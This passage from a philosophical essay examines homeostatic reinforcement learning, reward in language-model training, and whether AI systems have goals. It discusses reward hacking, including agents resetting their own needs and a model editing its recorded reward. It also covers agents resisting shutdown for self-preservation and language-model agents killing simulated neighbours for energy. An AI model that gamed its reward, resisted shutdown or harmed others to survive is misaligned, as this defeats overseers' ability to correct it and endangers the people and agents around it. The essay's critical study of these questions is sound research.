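One tiny robot can't show that all value systems drift, and Rohde and Di Paolo present it as an illustration of a conceptual point, not a model of a brain. Its sensors were so poor that it had to use its own movements to estimate distance. If a sensor could measure brightness, and brightness fell steadily with distance, a signal based on brightness would be right however the robot moved. Selecting for a high signal would then bring the robot to the light. Darwin III's preference for seeing is similar, since stimulation at the centre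 of the retina shows that something is there regardless of how the eye moved. But this value tracks only that stimulation, so an eye that stared at a lamp all day would score very well.

The estimator also did not help the robot do anything. An animal's valuations affect what it does, and animals whose valuations are badly wrong tend to leave fewer offspring. The second experiment removed that pressure for accuracy, because the robots no longer had to reach any lights. A frozen estimate will often go wrong under these conditions. Ordinary value functions are also accurate only for a given way of acting, but DQN keeps correcting its estimates as its play changes. Semantic drift is therefore a good argument against optimising an uncorrected estimate, but not against learned valuations in general. Those valuations still need a measure of success that stays accurate whatever the agent does, which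 in DQN is the reward.

A defender of valuations could reply that real valuations have to work across many behaviours. Suppose evolution had tested the same estimator in robots with a hundred ways of moving. A preference for light on the left would have failed in robots that circled clockwise, with the light on their right. Only a signal that tracked closeness to the light would have done well in all of them. For a similar reason, Berke and colleagues' simulated agents developed accurate vision when they had to use it for many tasks.

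This is the best reply available, and it suggests a useful test, which is to change how an agent behaves and see whether its valuation still matches its success. But an animal's ancestors tried only some of the possible behaviours, so passing the test is a matter of degree. The test also narrows down what a valuation is about without settling it. A signal that was accurate for every way of moving could be about brightness, closeness or success, because these go together as long as the task is to reach lights. If the task became staying 50 units away from them, a signal of closeness would no longer be a signal of success.

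Di Paolo and colleagues prefer a robot with no value circuit. In a 2000 experiment, Di Paolo evolved a light-seeking robot whose neurons adjust their connections to keep their activity within a target range, an idea borrowed from Ashby. He selected robots both for reaching lights and for keeping their neurons in range. When he swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first drove away from the lights. Its connections then changed, and it eventually approached the lights again, although none of its ancestors had experienced such a swap.

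Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that light has a positive value for this robot, and that the value belongs to the whole system and its surroundings rather than to any one part. The robot's recovery is impressive, and Rohde and Di Paolo's robot could do nothing similar. However, the neurons regulate their own activity, not the distance to the light. Stable neural activity accompanies movement toward the light because evolution selected for both. If another way of moving also kept the neurons in range, the robot could settle into it and never return to the light.

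## Agents built with bodily needs

Di Paolo's light-seeking robot could have kept its neurons in range without reaching a light, because nothing about the light kept them there. A more direct approach is to give an agent something it can run out of, such as fuel, and base its reward on how much it has left. Researchers call this *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar near the levels it needs. If survival can give artificial agents meanings and goals, these agents are obvious candidates, because their designers reward them for looking after themselves.

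### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave the theory its standard form. Each internal quantity has a *set point*, the level at which it should be, and the agent's *drive* is its distance from its set points. An outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

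Suppose an agent needs only energy, with a set point of 100 and a drive of (100 − level)². A meal raises its energy level by 20.

| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a starving agent, worthless to one that is nearly full, and a punishment to one that is already full. Squaring the distance also makes the agent cautious. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents preferred a steady food supply to a risky one with the same average, because one large shortfall raises the drive more than several small ones.

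Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this reward amounts to keeping the body stable. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step, and γ for the discount on later rewards. If the agent ends at its set point,

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it earns the most by keeping its later drives low. For example, an agent at level 60 might eat one meal now and another at the next step, or wait one step before starting. With γ = 0.9, starting now earns 1,560 and waiting earns 1,404. Without discounting, γ is 1, so the second term disappears and both plans earn 1,600. The agent would earn the same if it nearly starved before eating. The proof therefore depends on discounting. It also covers only distance from the set points, not whether those set points keep the agent alive.

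Under this formula, the value function ranks hunger above fullness, because a hungry agent has more relief ahead of it. The function gives the total reward still to come, which is 1,560 for an agent at level 60 with food available and 0 for an agent that is at level 100 and can stay there. The agent won't starve itself for the relief, since dropping from 100 to 60 gives a reward of −1,600 and the relief then adds only 0.9 × 1,560 = 1,404. But the value function still puts these situations in the wrong order for the tracking condition, like the robot valuation that scored a low battery above the dock.

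If a designer instead made the agent's reward at each step the negative of its drive, the best behaviour would be the same, but the value function would rank fullness above hunger. So two agents can look after themselves equally well while their value functions rank the same situations in opposite orders.

### When the body is wrong about food

Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals use taste and smell to estimate what a meal will do for them. The estimate can be wrong. On this theory, animals like saccharin, which has no calories, because it tastes as if it will relieve hunger. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents did the same, because they could not taste the water from the tube.

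An estimate of nourishment can differ from the nourishment the body gets, so this valuation has more room for error than the simulated bacterium's. If an animal corrects its estimate after digesting, we have good reason to say that the estimate is about nourishment. If evolution has fixed the response to sweetness, the estimate might just mean "sweet", which is the same problem as with the frog's signal.

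Keramati and Gutkin also discuss an experiment in which rats received a cue every day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop became smaller over eight days as the rats learned to warm up in advance. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents learned to prepare in the same way, so an agent with needs can act before a need arises. This counts against the claim in *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that simple homeostatic signals are primarily reactive.

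A reward based on needs can also lead an agent away from its set point. To model very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus to the reward. With a bonus of 400, the meal in the example is worth 400 at level 90 and 0 at level 100, so the agent behaves as if its set point were 110. Simulated agents that ate this food settled above their set point, although it was no more nutritious than normal food.

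### Three needs in three worlds

Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), in *Hedonic Value*, built a simulated agent with three drives, hunger, fatigue and curiosity. It could eat, rest or interact with an object, each of which relieved one drive. It learned by an *actor-critic* method, in which one part of the program, the critic, predicts reward, another, the actor, chooses behaviour, and both learn from the prediction errors. Relieving a drive earned more reward when the agent was already close to comfort.

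The experiment ran the agent 20 times in each of three worlds and measured how many behaviours the agent needed, after learning, to go from a random state of need to satisfaction.

| World | What objects offered | Behaviours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | every object allowed all three behaviours | 11 |
| Abundant | half were food, half were shelter, and all allowed interaction | 18 |
| Scarce | each object allowed only one behaviour | 26 |

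The trained agent's choice matched its most urgent drive 72 per cent of the time in the ideal world and 65 per cent in the abundant world. These figures are high given that the program made the agent choose at random 20 per cent of the time. In the scarce world, the agent mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed, which is sensible because an agent that finds shelter but waits for food may wait a long time.

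Cos and colleagues conclude that rewards should depend on an agent's internal state. Their experiment shows that such an agent can adapt to different worlds, but not that its needs were responsible, because they didn't run a comparison agent with a fixed reward. They also gave the agent a figure for how rare objects were in each world and used it to scale the reward. One of the three drives, curiosity, had nothing to do with survival, since the agent could keep running however restless it became. Curiosity still entered the reward in the same way as hunger, and the mechanism works for any quantity that a designer wants the agent to regulate.

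### A network that feeds on digits

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, complain that earlier artificial needs were arbitrary numbers labelled "homeostatic", which a system could neglect without damage to itself. They wanted a network that would damage its own ability to learn if it neglected its needs.

Their network recognised handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 lowered its *learning rate*, which determines how much the network changes after each example, and 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could apply or block the effect of the current digit. It tested both options on simulated versions of itself, using the most recent images, and applied the effect if this improved accuracy.

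To make the environment unpredictable, they repeatedly chose two digits and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 might count as a 9. They trained 20 networks of each kind. With up to about ten swaps per pass through the training data, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the needy one. With 500 swaps per pass, the ordinary network's performance fell almost to guessing, while the needy network kept improving. Networks whose learning rate drifted at random gave very uneven results.

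Man and colleagues credit the advantage to the network's having "skin in the game", but a simpler explanation is that it learns faster when labels keep changing. Any network that tested different learning rates on recent images could adjust its rate in the same way, without needing to feed on digits. They didn't include such a network, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare theirs with standard methods of adjusting the learning rate.

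It is also doubtful that the network was vulnerable to its own mistakes, as a person is when they mistake a poisonous mushroom for an edible one. In the published pseudocode, the effect depends on how the network classifies the digit, so if it misclassifies a 3 as an 8, it still gets the increase for an 8.

Man and colleagues deny that their network does reinforcement learning, because its aim is "simply to keep playing the game". But in the pseudocode, the game continues whatever the learning rate is. What the network accepts depends on its accuracy on images that people have labelled.

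### The case for real vulnerability

In 2019 Man and Damasio proposed building machines with a process like homeostasis, which could give them something like feelings to motivate and evaluate their behavior. Man and colleagues later argued that what a system senses becomes meaningful to it when it bears on keeping the system intact.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into two conditions. First, the world must be able to alter the agent's sensors, its means of acting and its decision process. A robot whose vision blurs as its energy runs low partly meets this condition. Second, the agent must be able to reach states from which it can't recover. Ordinary training usually lacks such states, because a program that loses a game starts another.

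They expect agents under these conditions to keep their options open. They measure this by *empowerment*, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it later, and is zero for a dead agent. They also expect these agents to cope better with unfamiliar surroundings and to care about others. The paper draws on other researchers' experiments but includes none of its own.

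Alex Kiefer, who worked on that paper, makes a stronger claim in an essay. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that a simulated agent can't have motivation of its own, whatever needs its programmers give it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A living body is full of small random fluctuations, and the organism's larger actions grow out of them.
2. A digital computer works by suppressing such fluctuations, so that each of its parts reliably stands for a 0 or a 1.
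3. The code therefore determines what a simulated agent does, and the energy running through the hardware contributes no impulse of its own.
4. An agent has desires of its own only if its actions originate within it, so a simulated agent has none.

Kiefer's alternative is *mortal computation*, in which the software can't be separated from the hardware and dies with it. Kiefer compares life to a fire, which people can start and shape but which then burns by itself. Enactivists have to explain why a candle flame isn't alive, whereas Kiefer accepts fire as the most basic form of life.

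The last step is the hardest to accept. Random fluctuations don't generally make an action more one's own, and most people would regard a hand tremor as less theirs than a deliberate movement. Kiefer can reply that the fluctuations have to be organised so that variation in the physical medium is itself variation in what the agent believes. That answers the tremor example, but the argument then depends largely on how the fluctuations are organised, and a computer can simulate organisation.

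### A prediction about reward hacking

Kiefer predicts that a capable simulated agent will hack its reward, such as by interfering with its sensors or editing the memory where its score is stored. On Kiefer's account, the agent has no reason to do anything else, so this tendency should grow with its intelligence. Living things sometimes hack their rewards too, as drug addiction shows, but Kiefer thinks they don't generally do so because they can also revise their own drives.

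An agent with a homeostatic objective aims for a moderate amount of something, so it has less reason to go to extremes. Kiefer grants that such objectives have some advantages but considers them a digression, because they would still be fixed code in a simulation.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether such objectives prevent hacking. Simulated agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They had growing needs to explore, pick things up and open doors, and were rewarded for relieving these needs according to Keramati and Gutkin's formula. Some agents could also take an action that reset all their needs to zero. Agents without this action learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, compared with 2 of 80 for agents that had it. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20.

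The agents would have earned the most reward by resetting their needs once or twice and still going to the goal. Relief could earn at most 0.75 in total, the drive's starting level, and reaching the goal quickly added almost 1. The agents didn't discover this plan, and their behaviour remained close to random. In one comparison, agents without needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset action learned it in only 1. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored learning in every run.

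These results support Kiefer's doubt that homeostatic rewards are enough, but not Kiefer's explanation. Kiefer argues that agents hack their rewards because their objective favours it. Here the objective favoured doing the task, and the agents were poor at pursuing that objective. A better learner should have reset its needs less and solved the task more, whereas Kiefer predicts the opposite trend. The remedy was also a small penalty rather than a new kind of hardware. A test of Kiefer's explanation would train similar agents on digital and mortal computers and compare how often they hacked their rewards. Kiefer's essay reports no such test.

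Metoyer's reset action shows one thing that a physical need could add. In the simulation, the need was just a number, so resetting it satisfied the need completely. A robot that reset its battery gauge would still have an empty battery and would soon stop. Its valuation would be wrong about the battery's charge, which the robot couldn't change by editing its own memory. A programmer could simulate a gauge and a battery separately, but the agent's error would then last only as long as the programmer kept the agent from resetting the simulated battery too.

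### Whose needs are they?

A critic can describe all these needs as reward. If the agent's situation includes its energy level, eating at level 40 and eating at level 90 are different events, and reinforcement learning has always allowed different events to earn different rewards. Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty agents already worked this way. The relabelling objection, which follows from the tracking condition for a game-playing program, therefore also applies to bodily needs.

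*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) subtracts a penalty for internal imbalance from the ordinary reward. It suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal damage, but subtraction alone can't guarantee that. If the penalty for the damage is 5 and the reward for the task is 10, the agent still gains 5 by damaging itself to complete the task.

The designer also chooses the set points. If the set point in the first example were 50 instead of 100, the meal at level 40 would be worth 0 instead of 2,000. Zhang and colleagues replace simple needs with seven values, including achievement and stewardship, for an agent in a simulated home. The designer can give the agent a different personality by changing the weights that determine how much each value counts. The designer even decides when a simulated agent dies, by setting the limit that a variable must reach,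 and can then start another run.

The best reply is that a designer can choose a robot's set point but can't simply decide how much charge its motors need, so the set point may be wrong whatever the designer wants. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, arguing that current AI systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values because they don't produce their own components. Enactivists consider living cells precarious because cells must keep producing their own components, and a robot with a battery isn't precarious in this way.

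Physical dependence is a real difference, but it can't be enough for meaning. A car engine seizes up without oil, and restarting it won't repair the damage. If a controller added oil whenever the pressure dropped, the engine would depend on the controller to survive, yet few people would say that oil meant anything to the engine. The danger to the engine doesn't explain why the controller's states would have content, so something about the controller itself would have to.

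Christov-Moore and colleagues partly avoid the dispute by defining death from the agent's perspective. A state is final if the agent can't recover from it on its own, even if someone outside could rebuild the agent. This definition is useful because it lets them propose simulations as test beds. But if a simulated death is final enough to produce values, then a physical body isn't necessary. If a simulated death isn't final enough, the simulations can't test the most important part of the theory.

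*Artificial Id* (2026) tries to keep the designer's purposes out by giving a controller no task-specific objective. It reports that an adaptive drive can arise from what happens to a body. However, it attributes agency to the continuing process of population and body, not to the temporary controller that occupies one body. If that is right, the process whose persistence sets the standard is different from the controller that chooses the actions.

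### Self-preservation and care

An agent whose goals rest on its own survival has a reason to resist being switched off, and the strength of that reason depends on the reward. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an agent can never expect more total reward than its present drive. An agent at its set point has a drive of zero, so it has no expected reward to lose by being switched off, whereas a hungry agent would lose the relief it was expecting.

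The incentive is much stronger for the agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose, because being switched off would reduce their empowerment to zero. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such agents might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and they hope that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share priorities with people, but they have not shown this. Mortal computation, which is supposed to give the agent a real stake in its survival, would make the problem worse by giving it more to lose. An operator can restart an ordinary program from a saved copy, whereas shutting down a mortal computer might destroy the agent for good.

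Kiefer answers that self-preservation isn't the essence of life. In Kiefer's view, living things have learned selfishness, but they have a more basic tendency towards change, which includes letting go of their own form. Kiefer finds similar ideas in Buddhism and other traditions. But an agent that isn't attached to its own form needn't be attached to anyone else's either. Kiefer admits that even plankton are deeply aligned with human beings by this standard, and that agreeing on particular values takes more.

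Man and Damasio answered that if machines with feelings of self-interest are dangerous, designers should give them more feelings, so that they can empathize with others and understand their interests. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a version of this idea with pairs of simulated agents. One agent could reach food, and the other depended on the first for every meal. Both lost energy over time, and if either went without food for too long, the run ended for both.

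An agent that cared only about its own energy rarely shared. Letting it observe its partner's energy made no difference. It learned to share only when its partner's need became part of its own drive:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

In one test, the agent with access to food moved along a row of five squares while its partner stayed trapped at the end farthest from the food. The agent had to infer its partner's energy from outward signs. Each version ran 20 times. Pairs survived about 350 steps when the agent only observed its partner, 2,147 when it shared its partner's drive, and up to 2,812 when it did both.

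Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this experiment in support of their proposal, but it partly counts against it. They expect agents to start caring for others because their survival depends on one another. In the experiment, the partner's death ended the run for both agents, and that alone produced no sharing. Keramati and Gutkin's formula may explain this, since a well-fed agent had no relief left to lose when the run ended. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that these agents weren't trying to keep their options open over a long future. That is true, so the experiment didn't test the way they expect care to develop. Adding the partner's welfare to the reward did produce sharing, but a designer could do that for an agent with no needs at all.

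This kind of care also has limits that matter for safety. Suppose two such agents have the needs in the first example and only one meal, and the agent holding it is at energy level 60. Eating the meal would reduce its own drive by 1,200. If its partner is at level 40, giving the meal away would reduce the partner's drive by 2,000, but the agent gives that reduction a weight of 0.5, so it counts as 1,000. The agent therefore eats the meal, although its partner is hungrier. If the partner is at level 20, the gift counts as 1,400 and the agent shares. A designer could raise the weight, but the agent's care would still extend only to its partner's energy. This drive gives the agent no reason to cooperate with a person who wants to switch it off, and it may give the agent another reason to resist, because it can't feed its partner once it is off.

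## Language models trained by reward

Yoshida and Man's agents shared food because their reward included a partner's hunger. A language model is a network that produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no hunger, and it is in the same condition after a bad answer as after a good one. But its makers do train it with reward, so it is a good test of whether reward can give meaning and goals to a system that isn't harmed when it fails.

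### How reward changes a model

Engineers begin with *pre-training*, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, a program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Post-training* then turns the network into an assistant, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by reward.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give answers scores that predict these choices, usually by this formula:

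P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88 per cent of the time. The language model then writes new answers. Training makes the high-scoring ones more probable but penalises the model for moving too far from its original version.

For problems with checkable answers, a program can give the reward instead, such as 1 for code that works and 0 for code that doesn't. In one common method, the model tries each problem several times. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the success scored 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes the success more likely and the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences.

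After release, the weights normally stay fixed and the model receives no reward. The reward model is a valuation, because it ranks answers as better or worse, but it is a separate network that the assistant doesn't need. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), doesn't use a reward model. It raises the probability of answers people preferred and lowers that of answers they rejected.

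An analyst can still calculate a score from the finished model. If training has balanced reward against the penalty perfectly, then

score = β × log(probability after training / probability before) + constant

where β is the strength of the penalty and the constant is the same for every answer to a given request. An answer that became twice as probable therefore scores higher than one whose probability stayed the same. But the analyst needs the original model's probabilities, which the finished model doesn't store. The formula would also give a score if engineers had changed the model by imitation alone. As with value functions, it is too easy to find a reward that fits.

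### What reward might add to meaning

Harnad's dictionary contained only symbols. A language model's internal states are vectors, or lists of numbers, but the same question applies to them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière illustrate the worry with a story from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages without knowing any English. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Even if neither castaway notices, the octopus's messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

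Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model, unlike the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, can have internal states that are about things in the world. In their view, a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. The first requirement is easy to meet, because the training text was written by people who deal with the world. Most people can likewise talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. The second requirement is harder to meet, because pre-training selects states for predicting the next token, and success at that depends on other text rather than on the things the text describes.

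Reward can supply the missing function. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers for factual accuracy alone, and engineers use DPO to train a model on the judges' choices. Training then preserves internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. Like other teleosemantic theories, this account allows for error, so a model that often makes things up may still have states with content.

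The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as preference training determined whether a model's states have meaning, since pre-training produces most of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output is separate from meaning, and that quite simple animals have meaningful states. The reply is fair, but it brings back the puzzle of the frog and its duplicate. If pre-training alone happened to produce the same weights as preference training, some of the two models' matching states would differ in content.

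They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough in limited domains. Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, developed internal states that matched the position of the pieces. When researchers changed one of these states to match a board where a piece belonged to the other player, the predicted moves changed to fit that board. If cases like this are common, reward adds less to meaning than the argument from preferences suggests.

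A more serious problem is that raters reward answers they believe, including false ones. Suppose raters prefer the more accurate answer in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and prefer an answer that repeats a popular misconception in the other 100. Agreement with the raters' beliefs explains all 1,000 choices, while truth explains only 900. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the raters mostly believe things because they are true. That helps to explain the 900, but it doesn't show that training selected for truth rather than agreement. The same difficulty arose with the frog's signal.

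### An audit of grounding

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, replace the yes-or-no question with a series of checks for a particular task. They ask whether the mechanisms are inside the agent, whether words and sentences have the intended meanings, whether small disturbances such as typos change those meanings only slightly, and whether familiar words work in new combinations. They also ask whether success at the task is what shaped the agent's internal states. Part of that check is to switch off a learned mechanism and measure the difference:

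effect = P(success with it on) − P(success with it off)

Suppose a robot is told to pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time with its mechanism for spatial relations and 50 per cent without it, the mechanism's effect on success is 0.4. The mechanism must also have come from training that rewarded this kind of success.

Language models do fairly well on tasks within language. Quigley and Maynard conclude that training selects models for success at tasks in the world only if it includes interaction or grounded feedback. They say that RLHF connects a model to truth only indirectly.

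Much of the disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière depends on what the raters do. Feedback on a question about ethanol's boiling point depends on ethanol if the rater looks up the answer before choosing, but not if the rater picks whichever answer sounds more expert. Grounded labels count as a connection to the world under the audit, so careful fact-checking might pass it. Training on checkable tasks also has a good claim to pass, at least for facts about computers. If a model writes a program, runs it and gets a reward when it works, the reward depends on what the program did.

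A robot body doesn't necessarily give a language model's states meaning. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and other software moves the robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Other systems, such as RT-2, do train the model on robot actions, and there the body may add something.

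### Feedback as valuation

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, give feedback a larger role. They argue that a purely predictive model learns which symbols go together but has no reason to treat any of them as better than others. To have a goal, an agent must rank situations as good or bad, and that ranking has to come from something outside the symbols. They call this valuation and give RLHF as an example. They give survival no special place, calling it "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" that a sufficiently complex digital task could replace.

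This is almost the reverse of Page's view, on which a standard set by engineers and raters can't give a system any valuation of its own. Ma and Narayanan are right that prediction alone doesn't rank outcomes, but RLHF ranks answers, not the situations they describe. "Your house is on fire" may be the best answer in a terrible situation, and a good reward model would give it a high score. A model trained this way has learned which answers people want, but it doesn't follow that it prefers good situations to bad ones.

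The feedback also stops when training ends, so if the feedback were the valuation, a released model would have no valuation. Ma and Narayanan could say that the model has learned the ranking. That is plausible, but they would then have to show that something in the model still does the ranking, and that training left more than a habit of giving certain answers.

### The signal, its purpose and the learned goal

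A reward signal can differ from what its designers meant it to measure, and both can differ from what the trained model pursues. Suppose engineers give a model a reward of 1 when its code passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise, intending the reward to measure whether the code works. The model might end up pursuing working code, passed tests or a high recorded reward.

| Situation | Pursues working software | Pursues passed tests | Pursues recorded reward |
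|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are correct, record is protected | writes working code | writes working code | writes working code |
| One test is wrong | writes working code and fails the test | satisfies the wrong test | satisfies the wrong test |
| Tests are correct, record is open to editing | writes working code | writes working code | edits the record |

If training contained only situations like the one in the first row, we can't tell from the training record which goal the model has. The model might also have no single goal, only many useful habits.

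In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that, by default, we should not expect an agent trained by reward to want reward, although many people discussing AI risk had assumed for years that it would. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward probably strengthens computations about rubbish and bins, because the robot was dealing with those at the time. This does not require the robot to represent the button.

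Turner's argument weakens Kiefer's claim that a simulated agent has no reason to do anything except raise its reward. But it doesn't rule out the last column of the table. If a model can find out how its reward works and earns more reward by acting on that information, training will strengthen the computations that use it. The resulting goal depends on what the model encountered in training and how it generalised.

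Butlin holds that training produces goals only if it selects outputs for what they make possible later. RLHF seems to qualify in a modest way, since each token becomes part of the input for the next one and the reward usually comes at the end. The case is stronger for a model trained to search files, edit them and run tests over hundreds of steps. DPO is closer to AlexNet's training, because the model adjusts to fixed pairs of answers and its own choices have no consequences. Two assistants that behave alike could therefore differ, like DQN and its copycat, in whether post-training gave them goals.

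Butlin (2023) adds in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that artificial agents may reasonably be said to act for reasons if they search ahead with a model of their environment. MuZero fits this description fairly well. A language model that writes out a plan and compares possible results before acting might fit it too, provided that the plan guides what it does. Neither condition involves survival or determines which of the three goals in the table the agent has.

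### Can anyone measure a goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that there is no objective way to find out whether a system is goal-directed. Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how directed an agent is towards a goal by how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing that goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

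Rajcic and Søgaard ask what exactly the mouse wants. The mouse could want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want the cheese now or be content to have it later. One can always describe the goal in more detail. Measuring the goal also becomes much harder if there are two mice, because each one's best move depends on what the other will do. The same problems arise if the agent is a language model and the suspected goal is to stop people from getting administrator access to its server.

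An agent's goals are also hard to identify by looking inside it, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, with no internal state for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, and that researchers should study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

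The experiment is the weakest part of the case. It shows only that two kinds of classifier couldn't identify a network's task from its raw weights. Many other methods could still work, and an obvious one is to give each network examples from both tasks and see which it sorts correctly. Butlin would also say that networks that only sort examples, like AlexNet, have no goals to find.

The problem of detail is more serious, but experiments can still show that some descriptions are better than others. If an experimenter replaces the cheese with yellow plastic and the mouse loses interest once it smells the plastic, "food" is a better description than "something yellow". No series of experiments will rule out every alternative, but that is true of most scientific hypotheses.

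Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) offer a way to accept part of the argument. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, and that a science of agency has to work with this. Speed is also relative to a frame, but a car's speed relative to the road is still a fact. Researchers can similarly specify a goal, an environment and a set of abilities, then measure how far an agent uses those abilities to reach that goal. Tom Everitt and colleagues do something like this by testing what a language model can do, then calculating how well it would perform if it used those abilities fully. If a model could finish 80 per cent of its tasks but finishes only 40 per cent, something other than a lack of skill explains the gap.

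This reply keeps measurement useful, but it implies that a valuation cannot determine an agent's goals by itself. Somebody still has to specify the candidate goals before measurement can be used to choose among them.

### Agents that must find energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents in a simulated world of 30 × 30 squares. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put, and 150 to have offspring. A food source gave 50 units. An agent that ran out of energy died and disappeared. Agents could see nearby squares, send messages, share energy, and kill other agents to take their energy.

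The prompt had no instruction to survive, but it did include the rules that the agents would die without energy and could "attack and kill" others. The agents were also prompted at each step to describe their "thoughts and feelings" before acting.

In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, or up to twice that if it killed its neighbour immediately. A second version added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poison zone, and the prompt included a warning that anyone who stepped on the poison would die soon.

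| Model | Attacks | Attacks when told it is a game | Followed instruction, safe route | Followed instruction, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
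| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, gave energy to its neighbour in 83 per cent of trials in the starvation test. In a separate experiment with plenty of food, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models absorb it in pre-training. They describe their results as evidence of survival instincts, but leave open whether the models have formed real goals or are matching patterns.

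The percentages and averages for the starvation test are consistent with only six trials per model and prompt, so GPT-4o's attacks fell from five of six trials to one of six. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The models are also more than a year old, and their behaviour varied too much for a general survival instinct to describe it well.

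Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's lower aggression when the prompt described the situation as a game points to a real instinct. But the agent had the same energy to lose under both prompts, and only the story differed. A model would produce the same result if it continued stories about starving people differently from stories about people playing a game.

The poison test is also ambiguous. The models that always obeyed got about 7 squares north on average when there was poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, even an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to enter the poison.

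Nothing in the simulation could harm the language model itself. When an agent died, the program stopped prompting the model for that agent's next move, and the model's weights did not change. People who think values require real vulnerability would therefore say that no survival was at stake.

### A valuation of survival or a learned pattern?

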